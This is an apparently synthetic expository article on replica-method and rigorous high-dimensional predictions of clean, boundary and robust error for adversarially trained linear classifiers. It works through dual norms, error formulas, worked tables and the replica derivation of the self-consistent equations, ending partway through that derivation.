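# Replica-method predictions of clean and robust error in high-dimensional linear models

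## Linear models, small attacks and the high-dimensional limit

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make the prediction wrong. Robust training, which many papers call adversarial training, fits the weights to training inputs altered by the worst such changes. It generally makes the classifier harder to attack, but often makes it less accurate on unattacked inputs.

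Both effects can be calculated for linear models with Gaussian data. When there are many training examples and many coordinates, the trained classifier's accuracy hardly depends on which examples are in the training set, and a small system of equations gives its value. Some researchers derive these equations with the replica method, a calculation from the physics of disordered magnets, while others derive equations of the same kind by rigorous proof.

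### Teacher and student

An exact calculation needs an assumption about where the data come from. The usual one is the teacher-student model. Each input x is a vector of d Gaussian numbers, in the simplest case independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden weight vector w⋆, the teacher, generates the label. The training procedure has access only to n pairs of inputs and labels, and it returns a second weight vector w, the student. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use label noise of the "probit" kind, which amounts to

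y = sign(w⋆·x/√d + τξ),

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number and τ sets the noise level. The student predicts sign(w·x/√d). The individual weights are of order 1, and the division by √d keeps the score w·x/√d of order 1 however large d becomes.

The noise sets a minimum error. If the teacher's squared length equals d, then τ = 0.5 reverses about 15 per cent of the labels, so even a student aligned exactly with the teacher would get that fraction of fresh inputs wrong.

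*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) covers both this model and the Gaussian mixture model, in which the label is drawn first and the input is then drawn from a Gaussian centred at w⋆ or −w⋆, depending on the label. Both papers also allow correlated coordinates.

Linear regression has the same structure but a numerical output. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) set y = w⋆·x plus Gaussian noise and measure the student w by its squared error (y − w·x)². The two measures of quality are the averages of this error with and without an attack, called risks, rather than fractions of wrong answers.

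### The attack and the dual norm

The attacker may add to each input a perturbation δ whose size, in some norm, is at most a budget ε. A norm measures the size of a vector, and the choice of norm determines which perturbations are within the budget. For example, a classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ (leaving out the factor 1/√d for now) gives the input (2, 0) a score of 6, so it correctly predicts the label +1.

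Under a Euclidean attack with budget 1, the attacker may move the input to any point within distance 1. The most damaging move, (−0.6, −0.8), points directly opposite the weight vector. It lowers the score by 5, to 1, and the prediction stays correct. Under an ℓ∞ attack with budget 1, the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1. The move (−1, −1) lowers the score by 7, to −1, and the prediction flips.

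The number 5 is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²), and 7 is the sum of its absolute values, |3| + |4|. Each is the dual norm D(w) for its attack, which is the largest change in the score w·x that a perturbation of unit size can cause. An attacker with budget ε can therefore shift the score by up to ε·D(w). For the general ℓp attack, which measures the size of a perturbation δ as (Σ|δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), the dual norm is the ℓp′ norm with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is therefore its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values.

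Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to argue that linearity alone is enough to make a model vulnerable. If the weights have average magnitude a, an ℓ∞ attack shifts w·x by ε·a·d, which grows with the number of coordinates although no coordinate changes by more than ε. Their logistic regression model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on the original images and 99 per cent under attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

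### Clean, robust and boundary error

Three error rates describe a classifier under attack:

- The clean error E_gen is the share of fresh, unperturbed inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- The robust error E_rob is the share that it gets wrong after the worst perturbation within the budget. The correct label remains the one that belonged to the unperturbed input.
- The boundary error E_bnd is the share that it classifies correctly but that some allowed perturbation can flip.

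Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the boundary error and the identity E_rob = E_gen + E_bnd. For a linear classifier, both terms on the right can be defined by the margin y(w·x)/√d, which is positive when the score has the correct sign. An input contributes to the clean error if its margin is negative, and to the boundary error if its margin is positive but smaller than ε·D(w)/√d, the distance by which the attacker can shift the score. Clean error therefore depends only on the direction of w, while boundary error also depends on the ratio of w's dual norm to the typical size of its scores.

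### Robust training

Ordinary training chooses the weights that minimise a loss g, summed over the training examples. The loss is a decreasing function of the margin, such as the hinge loss max(1 − t, 0) or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)). Most versions add a regulariser r(w), a penalty on large weights, with strength λ. Robust training inserts a maximisation over perturbations:

minimise over w: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε_t of g(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)/√d) + λ r(w).

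The person training the model chooses the training budget ε_t, which need not equal the attacker's test budget ε_g.

In a deep network the inner maximum has no simple formula, and the training algorithm has to search for a bad perturbation at every step. In a linear model the search is unnecessary. Because g is decreasing, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most, and the dual norm gives the size of that drop. The objective becomes

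minimise over w: Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d − ε_t D(w)/√d) + λ r(w).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this form for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, where D(w) is the ℓ1 norm. It resembles ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty, but they pointed out that the attack term is inside the loss rather than added to it. Its effect therefore fades for examples whose margin is already so large that the loss is nearly flat, whereas a penalty acts on the weights regardless of the data.

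In regression, the attacker pushes the prediction further from the target, on whichever side it already lies. The worst-case squared error is therefore (|y − w·x| + ε D(w))², so the maximum over attacks again has an explicit formula.

### The tradeoff reported in 2018 and 2019

Experiments with neural networks motivated these calculations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on data sets of different sizes, with and without robust training, and compared their accuracy on clean images. Robust training raised clean accuracy when there were few examples, most visibly on the MNIST handwritten digits. The gain shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the robustly trained networks were less accurate on clean images than the others.

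To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built a distribution in which it is unavoidable. One feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. Many other features are Gaussian, each with its mean shifted slightly towards the label. Averaging these weak features gives more than 99 per cent clean accuracy, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of twice the shift can reverse the shift in every one. They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − c on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most 19c, so 99 per cent clean accuracy allows no more than 19 per cent robust accuracy. More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

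Zhang and colleagues gave a starker example. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels has a clean error of 0 but a robust error of 1, since every point is within ε of a change of label. A classifier that always answers +1 has clean and robust errors that are both one half, so the classifier with the lowest clean error does not have the lowest robust error.

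Both constructions show that a conflict can exist, but they do not explain why robust training in the experiments helped with few examples and hurt with many. Explaining this pattern requires a theory in which the sample size appears explicitly.

### Samples and dimension growing together

Such a theory already existed for ordinary training. Physicists had studied learning since the 1980s with tools designed for spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact at random. *Neural networks* (2023) explains that in their analogy, the training data play the role of the material's frozen randomness. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) traces the teacher-student model to Gardner in 1989 and the first learning curves to Györgyi in 1990. It adds that these results had almost no influence on machine learning at the time.

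Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used replica theory to calculate how a network's error falls as examples accumulate. They found that, in a very large network, the number of examples n generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights d for the error to fall by a finite amount. The natural variable is therefore the sample ratio α = n/d, and the natural limit is the proportional limit, in which n and d go to infinity while α stays fixed. The student would learn almost nothing about the teacher if n stayed fixed while d grew, and the effects of scarce data would disappear if n grew much faster than d. These effects persist at a fixed ratio, so one can ask what the error is with half, twice or ten times as many examples as weights.

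In the high-dimensional limit, the errors also stop depending on the random draw of the data. The squared length of a Gaussian input, divided by d, has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is 0.14 at d = 100 and 0.014 at d = 10,000. The student's randomness is far more complicated because it depends on every training example, but a few of its summary quantities also fluctuate less as d grows. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, prove that for ℓp attacks three numbers determine the limiting errors: the student's overlap with the teacher, its Euclidean size and its size in the dual norm. These limiting results can be useful even at moderate dimensions. Taheri and colleagues found that their formulas agreed closely with results from classifiers trained in only 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs.

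### Scaling the attack budget

The limit d → ∞ is informative only if the attack stays comparable in strength to the signal. Taheri and colleagues explain this condition by comparing two terms in the robust objective, the margin, which is of order 1, and the attack term ε·D(w)/√d, whose order depends on the norm. For a Euclidean attack, D(w) is the length of w, which is about √d when the weights are of order 1, so a constant budget ε shifts the margin by a constant amount. For an ℓ∞ attack, D(w) is the sum of the d absolute values of the weights, which is about d, so the shift is of order ε√d and ε has to shrink like 1/√d to keep it constant.

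For example, suppose every weight of the student is +1 or −1, so that its score on a fresh input is standard Gaussian and an ℓ∞ attack shifts that score by ε√d. The attacker can flip the prediction whenever the absolute value of the score is smaller than the shift. The table gives the share of inputs whose predictions can be flipped under three rules for the budget ε, which all give the same value at d = 100.

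| ℓ∞ budget ε | d = 100 | d = 400 | d = 2,500 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 68% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5/√d | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 5/d | 38% | 20% | 8% | 4% |

If the budget shrinks too slowly, every prediction eventually flips and all students look equally bad, and if it shrinks too fast, robust error merges with clean error. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) show that for general ℓp attacks on inputs of unit variance, the budget must be of order d^(1/2 − 1/p′), which is constant for p = 2 and 1/√d for p = ∞. Their inputs have variance 1/d, so their budgets carry an extra factor of 1/√d, and a Euclidean budget that is constant here is of order 1/√d in their paper. Javanmard and colleagues let the teacher's squared length and the noise variance grow with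 the dimension and divide the risks by the dimension, which also leaves the Euclidean budget constant.

Attacks on this scale are small relative to the input. At d = 10,000, a typical input has Euclidean length 100, so a Euclidean attack of size 0.5 moves it by 0.5% of its length. The rule assumes that the student spreads its weight over many coordinates. An ℓ∞ attack of order 1/√d would barely affect a student that relied on a single coordinate, because such an attack works by adding up many tiny changes.

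### Exact predictions and upper bounds

Much of learning theory consists of upper bounds on error. Zhang and colleagues proved one for robust error that holds for every data distribution, and the classical bounds on clean error, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, are equally general. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that these classical bounds are nearly the best possible for the worst distribution, but that on a particular distribution the true error can follow a quite different curve, sometimes with sudden drops. The classical bounds also guarantee nothing when there are fewer examples than the complexity of the model class. For a linear classifier, that complexity is about the number of weights, so the bounds are uninformative when α < 1.

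Upper bounds are unreliable for comparing two training methods, because the method with the lower bound may have the higher error. Once α, the noise level, the loss, the regulariser and the two budgets are fixed, an exact prediction gives the values to which the clean and robust errors converge. Comparing these values for two methods gives both the size and the sign of the difference between their limiting errors. However, the prediction holds only for the data model it assumes.

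An "exact" formula in this sense may still lack a proof. Haussler and colleagues noted in the 1990s that the replica method gives exact results when used correctly, but relies on an exchange of limits that nobody had justified. Javanmard and colleagues and Taheri and colleagues proved their formulas for robust training by using a theorem that compares one Gaussian random process with a simpler one, rather than the replica method.

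## How a weight vector's direction sets its clean and robust error

With Gaussian inputs, the student's clean and robust errors depend on only two properties of its weight vector, however the student was trained. The alignment ϑ is the cosine of the vector's angle to the teacher, and the attack ratio ϰ measures how far an attacker can shift the student's score, relative to the score's typical size. Doubling the weights doubles both the scores and the shifts, so the errors depend only on the vector's direction.

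### The same shift for every input

Since an attacker with budget ε can shift w·x by up to ε·D(w) in either direction, the lowest margin the attacker can produce is

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ)/√d = y w·x/√d − ε D(w)/√d.

The last term does not contain x, so the worst perturbation lowers every margin by the same amount. This perturbation is the same for every input with a given label, and it changes sign with the label.

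Tanner and colleagues study a more flexible attack, in which the allowed perturbations fill an ellipsoid, δᵀS⁻¹δ ≤ ε², for some positive definite matrix S. The attacker can move an input farther along the ellipsoid's longer axes. The dual norm becomes D(w) = √(wᵀSw), and the identity still holds.

An attacker can therefore change the prediction for an input exactly when ε·D(w) is at least |w·x|, a condition that Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) state for any distribution of the data. The vulnerable inputs form a slab around the decision boundary. Every input in the slab counts towards the robust error, because the student either misclassifies it already or does so after the attack. An input outside the slab counts only if the student misclassifies it without an attack.

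### Two correlated Gaussian scores

An input has d coordinates, but its label and its prediction depend on just two sums, the teacher's score w⋆·x/√d and the student's score w·x/√d. If the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, these two scores are jointly Gaussian with mean 0. Their variances and covariance are

ρ = w⋆ᵀΣw⋆/d, q = wᵀΣw/d, m = w⋆ᵀΣw/d,

and their correlation is the alignment ϑ = m/√(ρq). When the coordinates are independent with variance 1, ϑ is the ordinary cosine of the angle between w and w⋆.

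Dividing the student's score by its standard deviation √q doesn't change any prediction, and it turns the attacker's shift into ε_g ϰ, where ε_g is the test budget and ϰ is the attack ratio. For Euclidean and ellipsoidal attacks, ϰ = D(w)/√(wᵀΣw). An ℓ∞ budget must shrink like 1/√d, so we write it as ε_g/√d, with ε_g constant. Then ϰ is the average absolute weight divided by √q.

Without label noise, the student is wrong when the two scores have opposite signs. To find the probability of this, picture the two scores, each divided by its standard deviation, as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions separated by the angle arccos(ϑ). The point comes from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, so it is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The projections have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an opening angle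 of arccos(ϑ). Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(ϑ) of the full circle, 2π, which gives

E_gen = arccos(ϑ)/π.

The boundary error requires the student to be right, but by less than the attacker's shift. Let φ be the density of a standard Gaussian variable and Φ(u) the probability that the variable is below u. The absolute value of the student's standardised score has density 2φ(ν) at ν > 0. When the student's standardised score equals ν, the teacher's is Gaussian with mean ϑν and variance 1 − ϑ², so the two have the same sign with probability Φ(ϑν/√(1 − ϑ²)). Multiplying the density by this probability and integrating over the slab gives

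E_bnd = ∫ from 0 to ε_g ϰ of 2φ(ν) Φ(ϑν/√(1 − ϑ²)) dν.

The integral is easy to evaluate numerically. Tanner and colleagues also express it through Owen's T function, which Donald Owen tabulated in 1956 to compute probabilities for correlated Gaussian pairs.

Label noise alters only one ingredient. The label is now the sign of the teacher's score plus τξ, a Gaussian variable with variance ρ + τ² instead of ρ. Its correlation with the student's score is ϑ/√(1 + τ²/ρ), and this number replaces ϑ in both formulas. Written out in terms of m and q, they become the error formulas in Theorem 3.1 of Tanner and colleagues:

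E_gen = arccos(m/√((ρ + τ²)q))/π,

E_bnd = ∫ from 0 to ε_g ϰ of 2φ(ν) Φ((m/√q)ν/√(ρ + τ² − m²/q)) dν.

For a fixed student, these formulas are exact in every dimension and can be derived without replicas or other methods for large systems. A trained student requires such methods because its m, q and ϰ depend on the training data and settle to predictable values only as d grows. For ℓp attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) give the same two formulas, with ϰ calculated from the corresponding dual norm.

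### Euclidean attacks on independent coordinates

Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the attack is Euclidean. The dual norm of w is then its length, and √(wᵀΣw) is also its length. The attack ratio is therefore 1 for every student, whichever way it points. With a budget of ε_g = 0.5 and no label noise, the formulas give these errors:

| Alignment ϑ | Angle to teacher | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
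|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.406 |
| 0.707 | 45° | 0.250 | 0.228 | 0.478 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.500 | 0.191 | 0.691 |

The 45° row is easy to check by hand. At 45°, ϑ/√(1 − ϑ²) equals 1, so the integrand is 2φ(ν)Φ(ν), the derivative of Φ(ν)². The boundary error is Φ(0.5)² − Φ(0)² = 0.478 − 0.250 = 0.228.

From the worst student in the table to the best, the boundary error doubles from 0.191 to 0.383, while the robust error falls at every step. Since ϰ is the same for every student, the slab always contains the same share of inputs, 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.383, and all of them count towards the robust error. A student with no alignment misclassifies half of them without an attack, so half count as clean error and half as boundary error. A perfectly aligned student classifies them all correctly without an attack, so they all count as boundary error.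 Better alignment therefore moves inputs in the slab from clean to boundary error without changing their total. Outside the slab, it corrects mistakes that the attacker cannot bring back, which lowers the robust error.

The derivatives confirm this at every alignment. If ϰ is constant and there is no label noise, a small increase in ϑ changes the errors at the rates

- clean error: −1/(π√(1 − ϑ²)),
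- boundary error: (1 − e^(−ε_g²ϰ²/(2(1 − ϑ²))))/(π√(1 − ϑ²)),
- robust error: −e^(−ε_g²ϰ²/(2(1 − ϑ²)))/(π√(1 − ϑ²)).

The rise in boundary error never fully cancels the fall in clean error, however large the budget, even with label noise. With τ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a perfectly aligned student has a clean error of 0.148 and a robust error of 0.408, while a student at 45° has 0.282 and 0.504.

At a constant ϰ, the robust error is lowest where the clean error is lowest, so minimising it does not require balancing clean error against boundary error. Tanner and colleagues infer that it does, because the two errors move in opposite directions. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) remark in the October 2024 version of their paper that clean error increases with alignment and boundary error decreases, but their own formulas imply the reverse.

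In this isotropic Euclidean setting, students therefore rank in the same order by clean error as by robust error. Robust training can lower a student's robust error here only by improving its alignment, which also lowers its clean error.

### When the attack ratio depends on direction

Clean error is lowest at the teacher's direction, whatever the attack. Clean and robust error therefore conflict only if some other direction has lower robust error than the teacher's. That direction is less aligned with the teacher, so its attack ratio must be lower by enough to compensate.

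How much is enough follows from the rates of change. Consider a student that turns gradually towards the teacher, with ϰ changing as it turns. Increasing ϰ widens the slab and raises the robust error at the rate 2ε_g φ(ε_g ϰ) Φ(z), where z = ε_g ϰϑ/√(1 − ϑ²). Comparing this with the gain from better alignment shows that turning towards the teacher raises the robust error when

dϰ/dϑ > φ(z)/(ε_g √(1 − ϑ²) Φ(z)).

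For ε_g = 0.5, ϰ = 1 and ϑ = 0.707, the right-hand side is 1.44. Increasing the alignment by 0.01 then lowers the robust error unless ϰ also rises by more than 0.0144.

The threshold drops towards zero as ϑ approaches 1. A nearly aligned student makes mistakes only on inputs very close to the decision boundary, which the attacker can flip anyway, so the misalignment from a small turn away from the teacher adds almost nothing to the robust error. If the turn also lowers ϰ in proportion to the angle, the teacher's direction does not have the lowest robust error, even for a small budget.

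Tanner and colleagues separate attack directions that force a tradeoff between clean and robust error from those that do not. Two extreme attacks on inputs with independent coordinates illustrate the difference. In the first, the attacker can move inputs only along a single direction u orthogonal to the teacher. The attack ratio is then the absolute cosine of the angle between w and u. This ratio is zero for the teacher, so without label noise the teacher has zero clean error and zero robust error, and a student can ignore u without increasing either error.

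If the attacker can instead move inputs only along the teacher's direction, the attack ratio equals |ϑ|, so greater alignment makes the student easier to attack. With ε_g = 0.5 and no noise, a perfectly aligned student has a robust error of 0.383. The lowest robust error, 0.372, occurs at an alignment of about 0.95, where the student misclassifies 10 per cent of unperturbed inputs. Clean and robust error therefore trade off, but a small fall in robust error requires a large rise in clean error.

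The same reasoning applies to the Gaussian mixture model, in which the inputs of the two classes are centred at μ and −μ. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that under a Euclidean attack, one direction h gives the lowest robust error of any linear classifier. It satisfies (Σ + cI)h = μ, where Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and c is a number that increases with the budget. When the budget is zero, h is Σ⁻¹μ, the direction with the lowest clean error. If all coordinates are independent with equal variance, increasing c only changes the length of h, so the same direction minimizes both clean and robust error. If the variances differ, the direction of h generally changes as the budget grows, because a coordinate with a small variance contributes little to the typical size of the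 score but is as easy to perturb as any other.

### An ℓ∞ attack and the cost of small weights

The ℓ∞ attack creates a conflict even when the coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Its attack ratio is

ϰ = (average of |wⱼ|)/√(average of wⱼ²).

This ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value. Concentrating the weight on fewer coordinates lowers it. If a fraction s of the weights are nonzero and equal in size, ϰ = √s, which is 0.32 for s = 0.1. Weights that look like draws from a Gaussian have ϰ = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

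This last value helps explain why Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) found higher robust errors under Euclidean attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks after scaling both budgets to the dimension. For Gaussian-like weights, the attack ratio is 1 under Euclidean attacks and 0.80 under ℓ∞ attacks. At ε_g = 0.5, a perfectly aligned student with such weights has a robust error of 0.383 against the Euclidean attack and 0.310 against the ℓ∞ attack.

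A teacher with one weight in ten equal to 9 and the rest equal to 1 illustrates the conflict. Its average absolute weight is 1.8 and its root mean square weight is 3, so a student that copies it has an attack ratio of ϰ = 0.6. A sparse student that keeps the large weights and sets the others to zero has an attack ratio of only 0.32. Its alignment with the teacher is still √0.9 ≈ 0.95, because the large weights account for nine tenths of the teacher's squared length. The small weights contribute little to the alignment but make up half of the teacher's sum of absolute values, which an ℓ∞ attacker exploits.

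Without label noise, the copy has a clean error of 0 and the sparse student has a clean error of 0.102. Their robust errors depend on the budget:

| ℓ∞ budget ε_g (actual budget ε_g/√d) | Robust error of the copy | Robust error of the sparse student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.177 |
| 1.0 | 0.451 | 0.270 |

Below an attack budget of about 0.3, the sparse student's higher clean error outweighs its protection against the attack. Above that budget, the sparse student has the lower robust error despite its higher clean error. Under a weak attack, removing the small weights completely raises the robust error, but shrinking them slightly would still lower it a little, because shrinking them reduces ϰ in proportion to the change.

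If we change only the attack's norm to Euclidean, the same two students rank in the same order by clean error and by robust error. Both then have ϰ = 1, and at ε_g = 0.5 the copy has a robust error of 0.383 and the sparse student has 0.389.

A low boundary error does not by itself indicate a good classifier, because concentrated weights can also be poorly aligned with the teacher. When ϑ is close to 0 and ε_g ϰ is small, the boundary error is approximately ε_g ϰ/√(2π), so it goes to zero if ϰ does. Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) observed this numerically in students trained against ℓ∞ attacks with very few examples. With an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, the boundary error went to zero as the sample ratio α did, whereas with other penalties it approached a positive constant. The clean error in that limit is one half, because the student has learned almost nothing about the teacher.

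## The replica calculation for robust training, step by step

A student's clean and robust errors depend on its overlap m with the teacher, its size q and its attack ratio ϰ. Finding these three numbers directly for a robustly trained student requires minimising a function of d weights. The replica method replaces that minimisation with a system of eight equations in eight unknowns.

Tanner and colleagues carry out the calculation for Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and an ellipsoidal training attack with matrix S. The student minimises

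L(w) = Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d − ε_t √(wᵀSw/d)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where g is a convex, decreasing loss and ε_t √(wᵀSw/d) is the amount by which the training attack lowers every margin.

### The training loss as an energy

In statistical physics, the probability of finding a system in a given state is proportional to e^(−β × energy), where β is the inverse of the temperature. A cold system, with large β, is almost always near its state of lowest energy. To use this for training, treat the weight vector as the state and the training loss as its energy. The result is the Gibbs distribution

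p(w) = e^(−βL(w))/Z, with Z = ∫ e^(−βL(w)) dw.

For a single weight with loss (w − 2)²/2, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centred at 2 with standard deviation 1/√β. At β = 1 the weight is often far from 2, but at β = 10,000 it is typically within 0.01 of the minimum.

The normalising constant Z, called the partition function, also contains the value of the minimum, because −(log Z)/β tends to the lowest value of L as β grows. The free energy is the average of this quantity over training sets, per weight:

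f = −E[log Z]/(βd).

At infinite β, it equals the lowest training loss divided by d. The calculation is useful mainly because it expresses this number in terms of m, q and a third quantity, P, and so gives their values for the trained student.

### Copies of the student

The calculation has to average log Z rather than Z, because a few rare training sets with enormous values of Z can dominate the average of Z. Suppose, for illustration, that log Z is Gaussian with mean d and variance d. Then (log Z)/d is close to 1 for almost every large training set, but the average of Z is e^(1.5d). Taking the logarithm after averaging and dividing by d would therefore give 1.5 instead of 1.

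Averaging a logarithm directly is difficult, so the calculation uses powers of Z. When r is small, Zʳ = e^(r log Z) is approximately 1 + r log Z, which gives the replica identity

E[log Z] = limit as r → 0 of (E[Zʳ] − 1)/r.

In the illustration, E[Zʳ] = e^(rd + r²d/2), and the limit is d, the correct answer.

If r is a positive integer, Zʳ is a product of r identical integrals, which we can write as one integral over r weight vectors w¹, …, wʳ. These vectors are the replicas, r copies of the student that share a training set. We find a formula for E[Zʳ] for positive integers r, then treat r as a real number and let it go to zero in that formula.

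### What remains after averaging over the data

For a given teacher, the training examples are independent, so the average over n examples is the nth power of the average over one:

E[Zʳ] = ∫ dw¹…dwʳ e^(−(βλ/2) Σ_a ‖wᵃ‖²) × (E exp[−β Σ_a g(y z_a − ε_t √P_a)])ⁿ.

The average on the right involves the input only through the teacher's score and the copies' scores z_a = wᵃ·x/√d. All these scores are jointly Gaussian, so their covariances determine the average. Three kinds of number therefore describe the copies:

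- m_a = w⋆ᵀΣwᵃ/d, the overlap of copy a with the teacher;
- Q_ab = wᵃᵀΣwᵇ/d, the overlap of copies a and b, or the size of a copy if a = b;
- P_a = wᵃᵀSwᵃ/d, the size of copy a as the training attack measures it.

With two copies, seven such numbers replace the 2d weights. Ordinary training uses the same m_a and Q_ab, and robust training against the exact worst-case attack adds only P_a. This addition is simple because the shift ε_t √P_a is the same for every input and so does not complicate the Gaussian average. Tanner and colleagues also track the student's squared length, which matters only for a "fast-gradient" attack that takes less computation, and two overlaps measured with the test attack's matrix, which they use to calculate errors after training.

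For a fixed training set, the copies are independent. Averaging over training sets couples them, because copies fitted to the same random examples tend to make the same mistakes.

### Conjugate variables and the largest exponent

The next step changes the integral over weights into an integral over overlaps, which requires the volume of weight space for each set of overlaps. Tanner and colleagues calculate this volume by introducing a conjugate variable, written with a hat, for every overlap. Each conjugate variable works like a Lagrange multiplier. For example, P̂ multiplies wᵀSw and forces it to equal dP.

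After this change, E[Zʳ] is an integral of e^(dΦ), where the exponent Φ depends only on the overlaps and their conjugates. Φ has three parts. The first contains products such as PP̂, which come from the constraints. The second is α times the logarithm of the average over one example, and depends on the loss and the labels. The third is the logarithm of the integral over weights, divided by d, and depends on the regulariser and the matrices Σ and S.

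For large d, the integral depends almost entirely on the point where Φ is stationary. At d = 10,000, lowering Φ by 0.01 reduces the contribution by a factor of e^100. Evaluating the integral therefore reduces to finding the values at which all first partial derivatives of Φ are zero.

### The replica-symmetric assumption

With r copies there are still about r²/2 overlaps, and it is unclear what that would mean for r close to zero. The replica-symmetric assumption removes the difficulty. The copies are interchangeable, so it takes all of them to have the same overlaps:

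m_a = m, P_a = P, Q_aa = Q, and Q_ab = q for any two different copies.

The conjugates follow the same pattern. Four numbers now describe the copies, whatever the value of r.

The difference V = Q − q measures how widely the copies scatter. Two copies have an average squared distance of 2V per weight, measured by the data covariance. Each copy's score on an input can then be written as

z_a = √q ν + √V ζ_a,

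where all copies share the standard Gaussian number ν and each has its own independent ζ_a.

### Letting r go to zero

For a given ν and a given label y, the copies' scores are independent and have the same distribution. The average over r copies is therefore the rth power of a single integral,

I(ν, y) = ∫ dz e^(−(z − √q ν)²/(2V))/√(2πV) × e^(−βg(yz − ε_t √P)).

Iʳ is defined for any real r, so we can now let r go to zero. The derivative of E[Iʳ] at r = 0 is E[log I], where the average is over one shared Gaussian variable and the label. The integral over weights simplifies in the same way. Its copies interact through a quadratic term, which a standard identity replaces with an average over one Gaussian vector shared by all the copies.

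### Letting β go to infinity

As the temperature falls, the copies gather around the minimiser of the training loss and the scatter between them shrinks in proportion to 1/β. Tanner and colleagues therefore replace V by V/β, so that the new V stays finite, and they rescale the conjugates to match. Inside I, the exponent becomes −β times

(z − ω)²/(2V) + g(yz − ε_t √P), with ω = √q ν.

For large β, only the z that minimises this expression matters. The minimum value is M(ω), the Moreau envelope of the loss, and the minimising z is given by the loss's proximal operator.

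These two functions describe what training does to a single example. Here ω is the score the student would give the example if it were left out of the training set, z is the score after training on it, and V determines how easily training moves a score. The best z is a compromise between a low loss and a small change from ω.

The hinge loss max(1 − t, 0) illustrates the compromise. Let u = yω be the margin before training on the example, and take V = 1. With an attack shift of 0.5, the loss is zero once the unattacked margin reaches 1.5.

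| Margin before, u | Margin after, yz | Loss if the margin stayed at u | Moreau envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Training does not move the first example, moves the second just far enough to remove its loss, and moves the third by V, the most that a hinge loss can move any example. Without the attack, an example with u = 1 would not have moved. Training with the attack is therefore affected by some examples that would have no effect on ordinary training.

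The free energy is now an expression without any copies or d-dimensional integrals:

f = stationary value of m m̂ + ½(V q̂ − q V̂ − P P̂) + α E[M(ω)] − (m̂² w⋆ᵀΣΛ⁻¹Σw⋆ + q̂ tr(ΣΛ⁻¹))/(2d),

with Λ = λI + V̂Σ + P̂S. The trace tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The expectation is over ν and the label.

### The eight equations

Setting the derivative with respect to each of the eight variables to zero gives the self-consistent equations. They are shortest when written with the pull h(u), which is the distance training moves an example's margin, divided by V. Because the proximal operator returns a minimiser, the pull equals −g′, the steepness of the loss at the example's attacked margin after training. The pull is never negative because the loss is decreasing.

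Four equations contain the loss, the labels and the number of examples:

- m̂ = α √(2/(π(ρ + τ²))) E₀[h(u)]
- q̂ = α E[h(u)²]
- V̂ = −α E[h′(u)]
- P̂ = α ε_t E[h(u)]/√P

E is the average over the margins u of fresh inputs. The ratio ν = u/√q has density 2φ(ν)Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)), where c = m/√((ρ + τ²)q) is the alignment after allowing for label noise. E₀ is the average over inputs on the boundary between the two labels, where the teacher's score plus the label noise is zero. For these inputs, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance q(1 − c²). Tanner and colleagues write the equation for m̂ as an integral over both labels, which reduces to the form used here.

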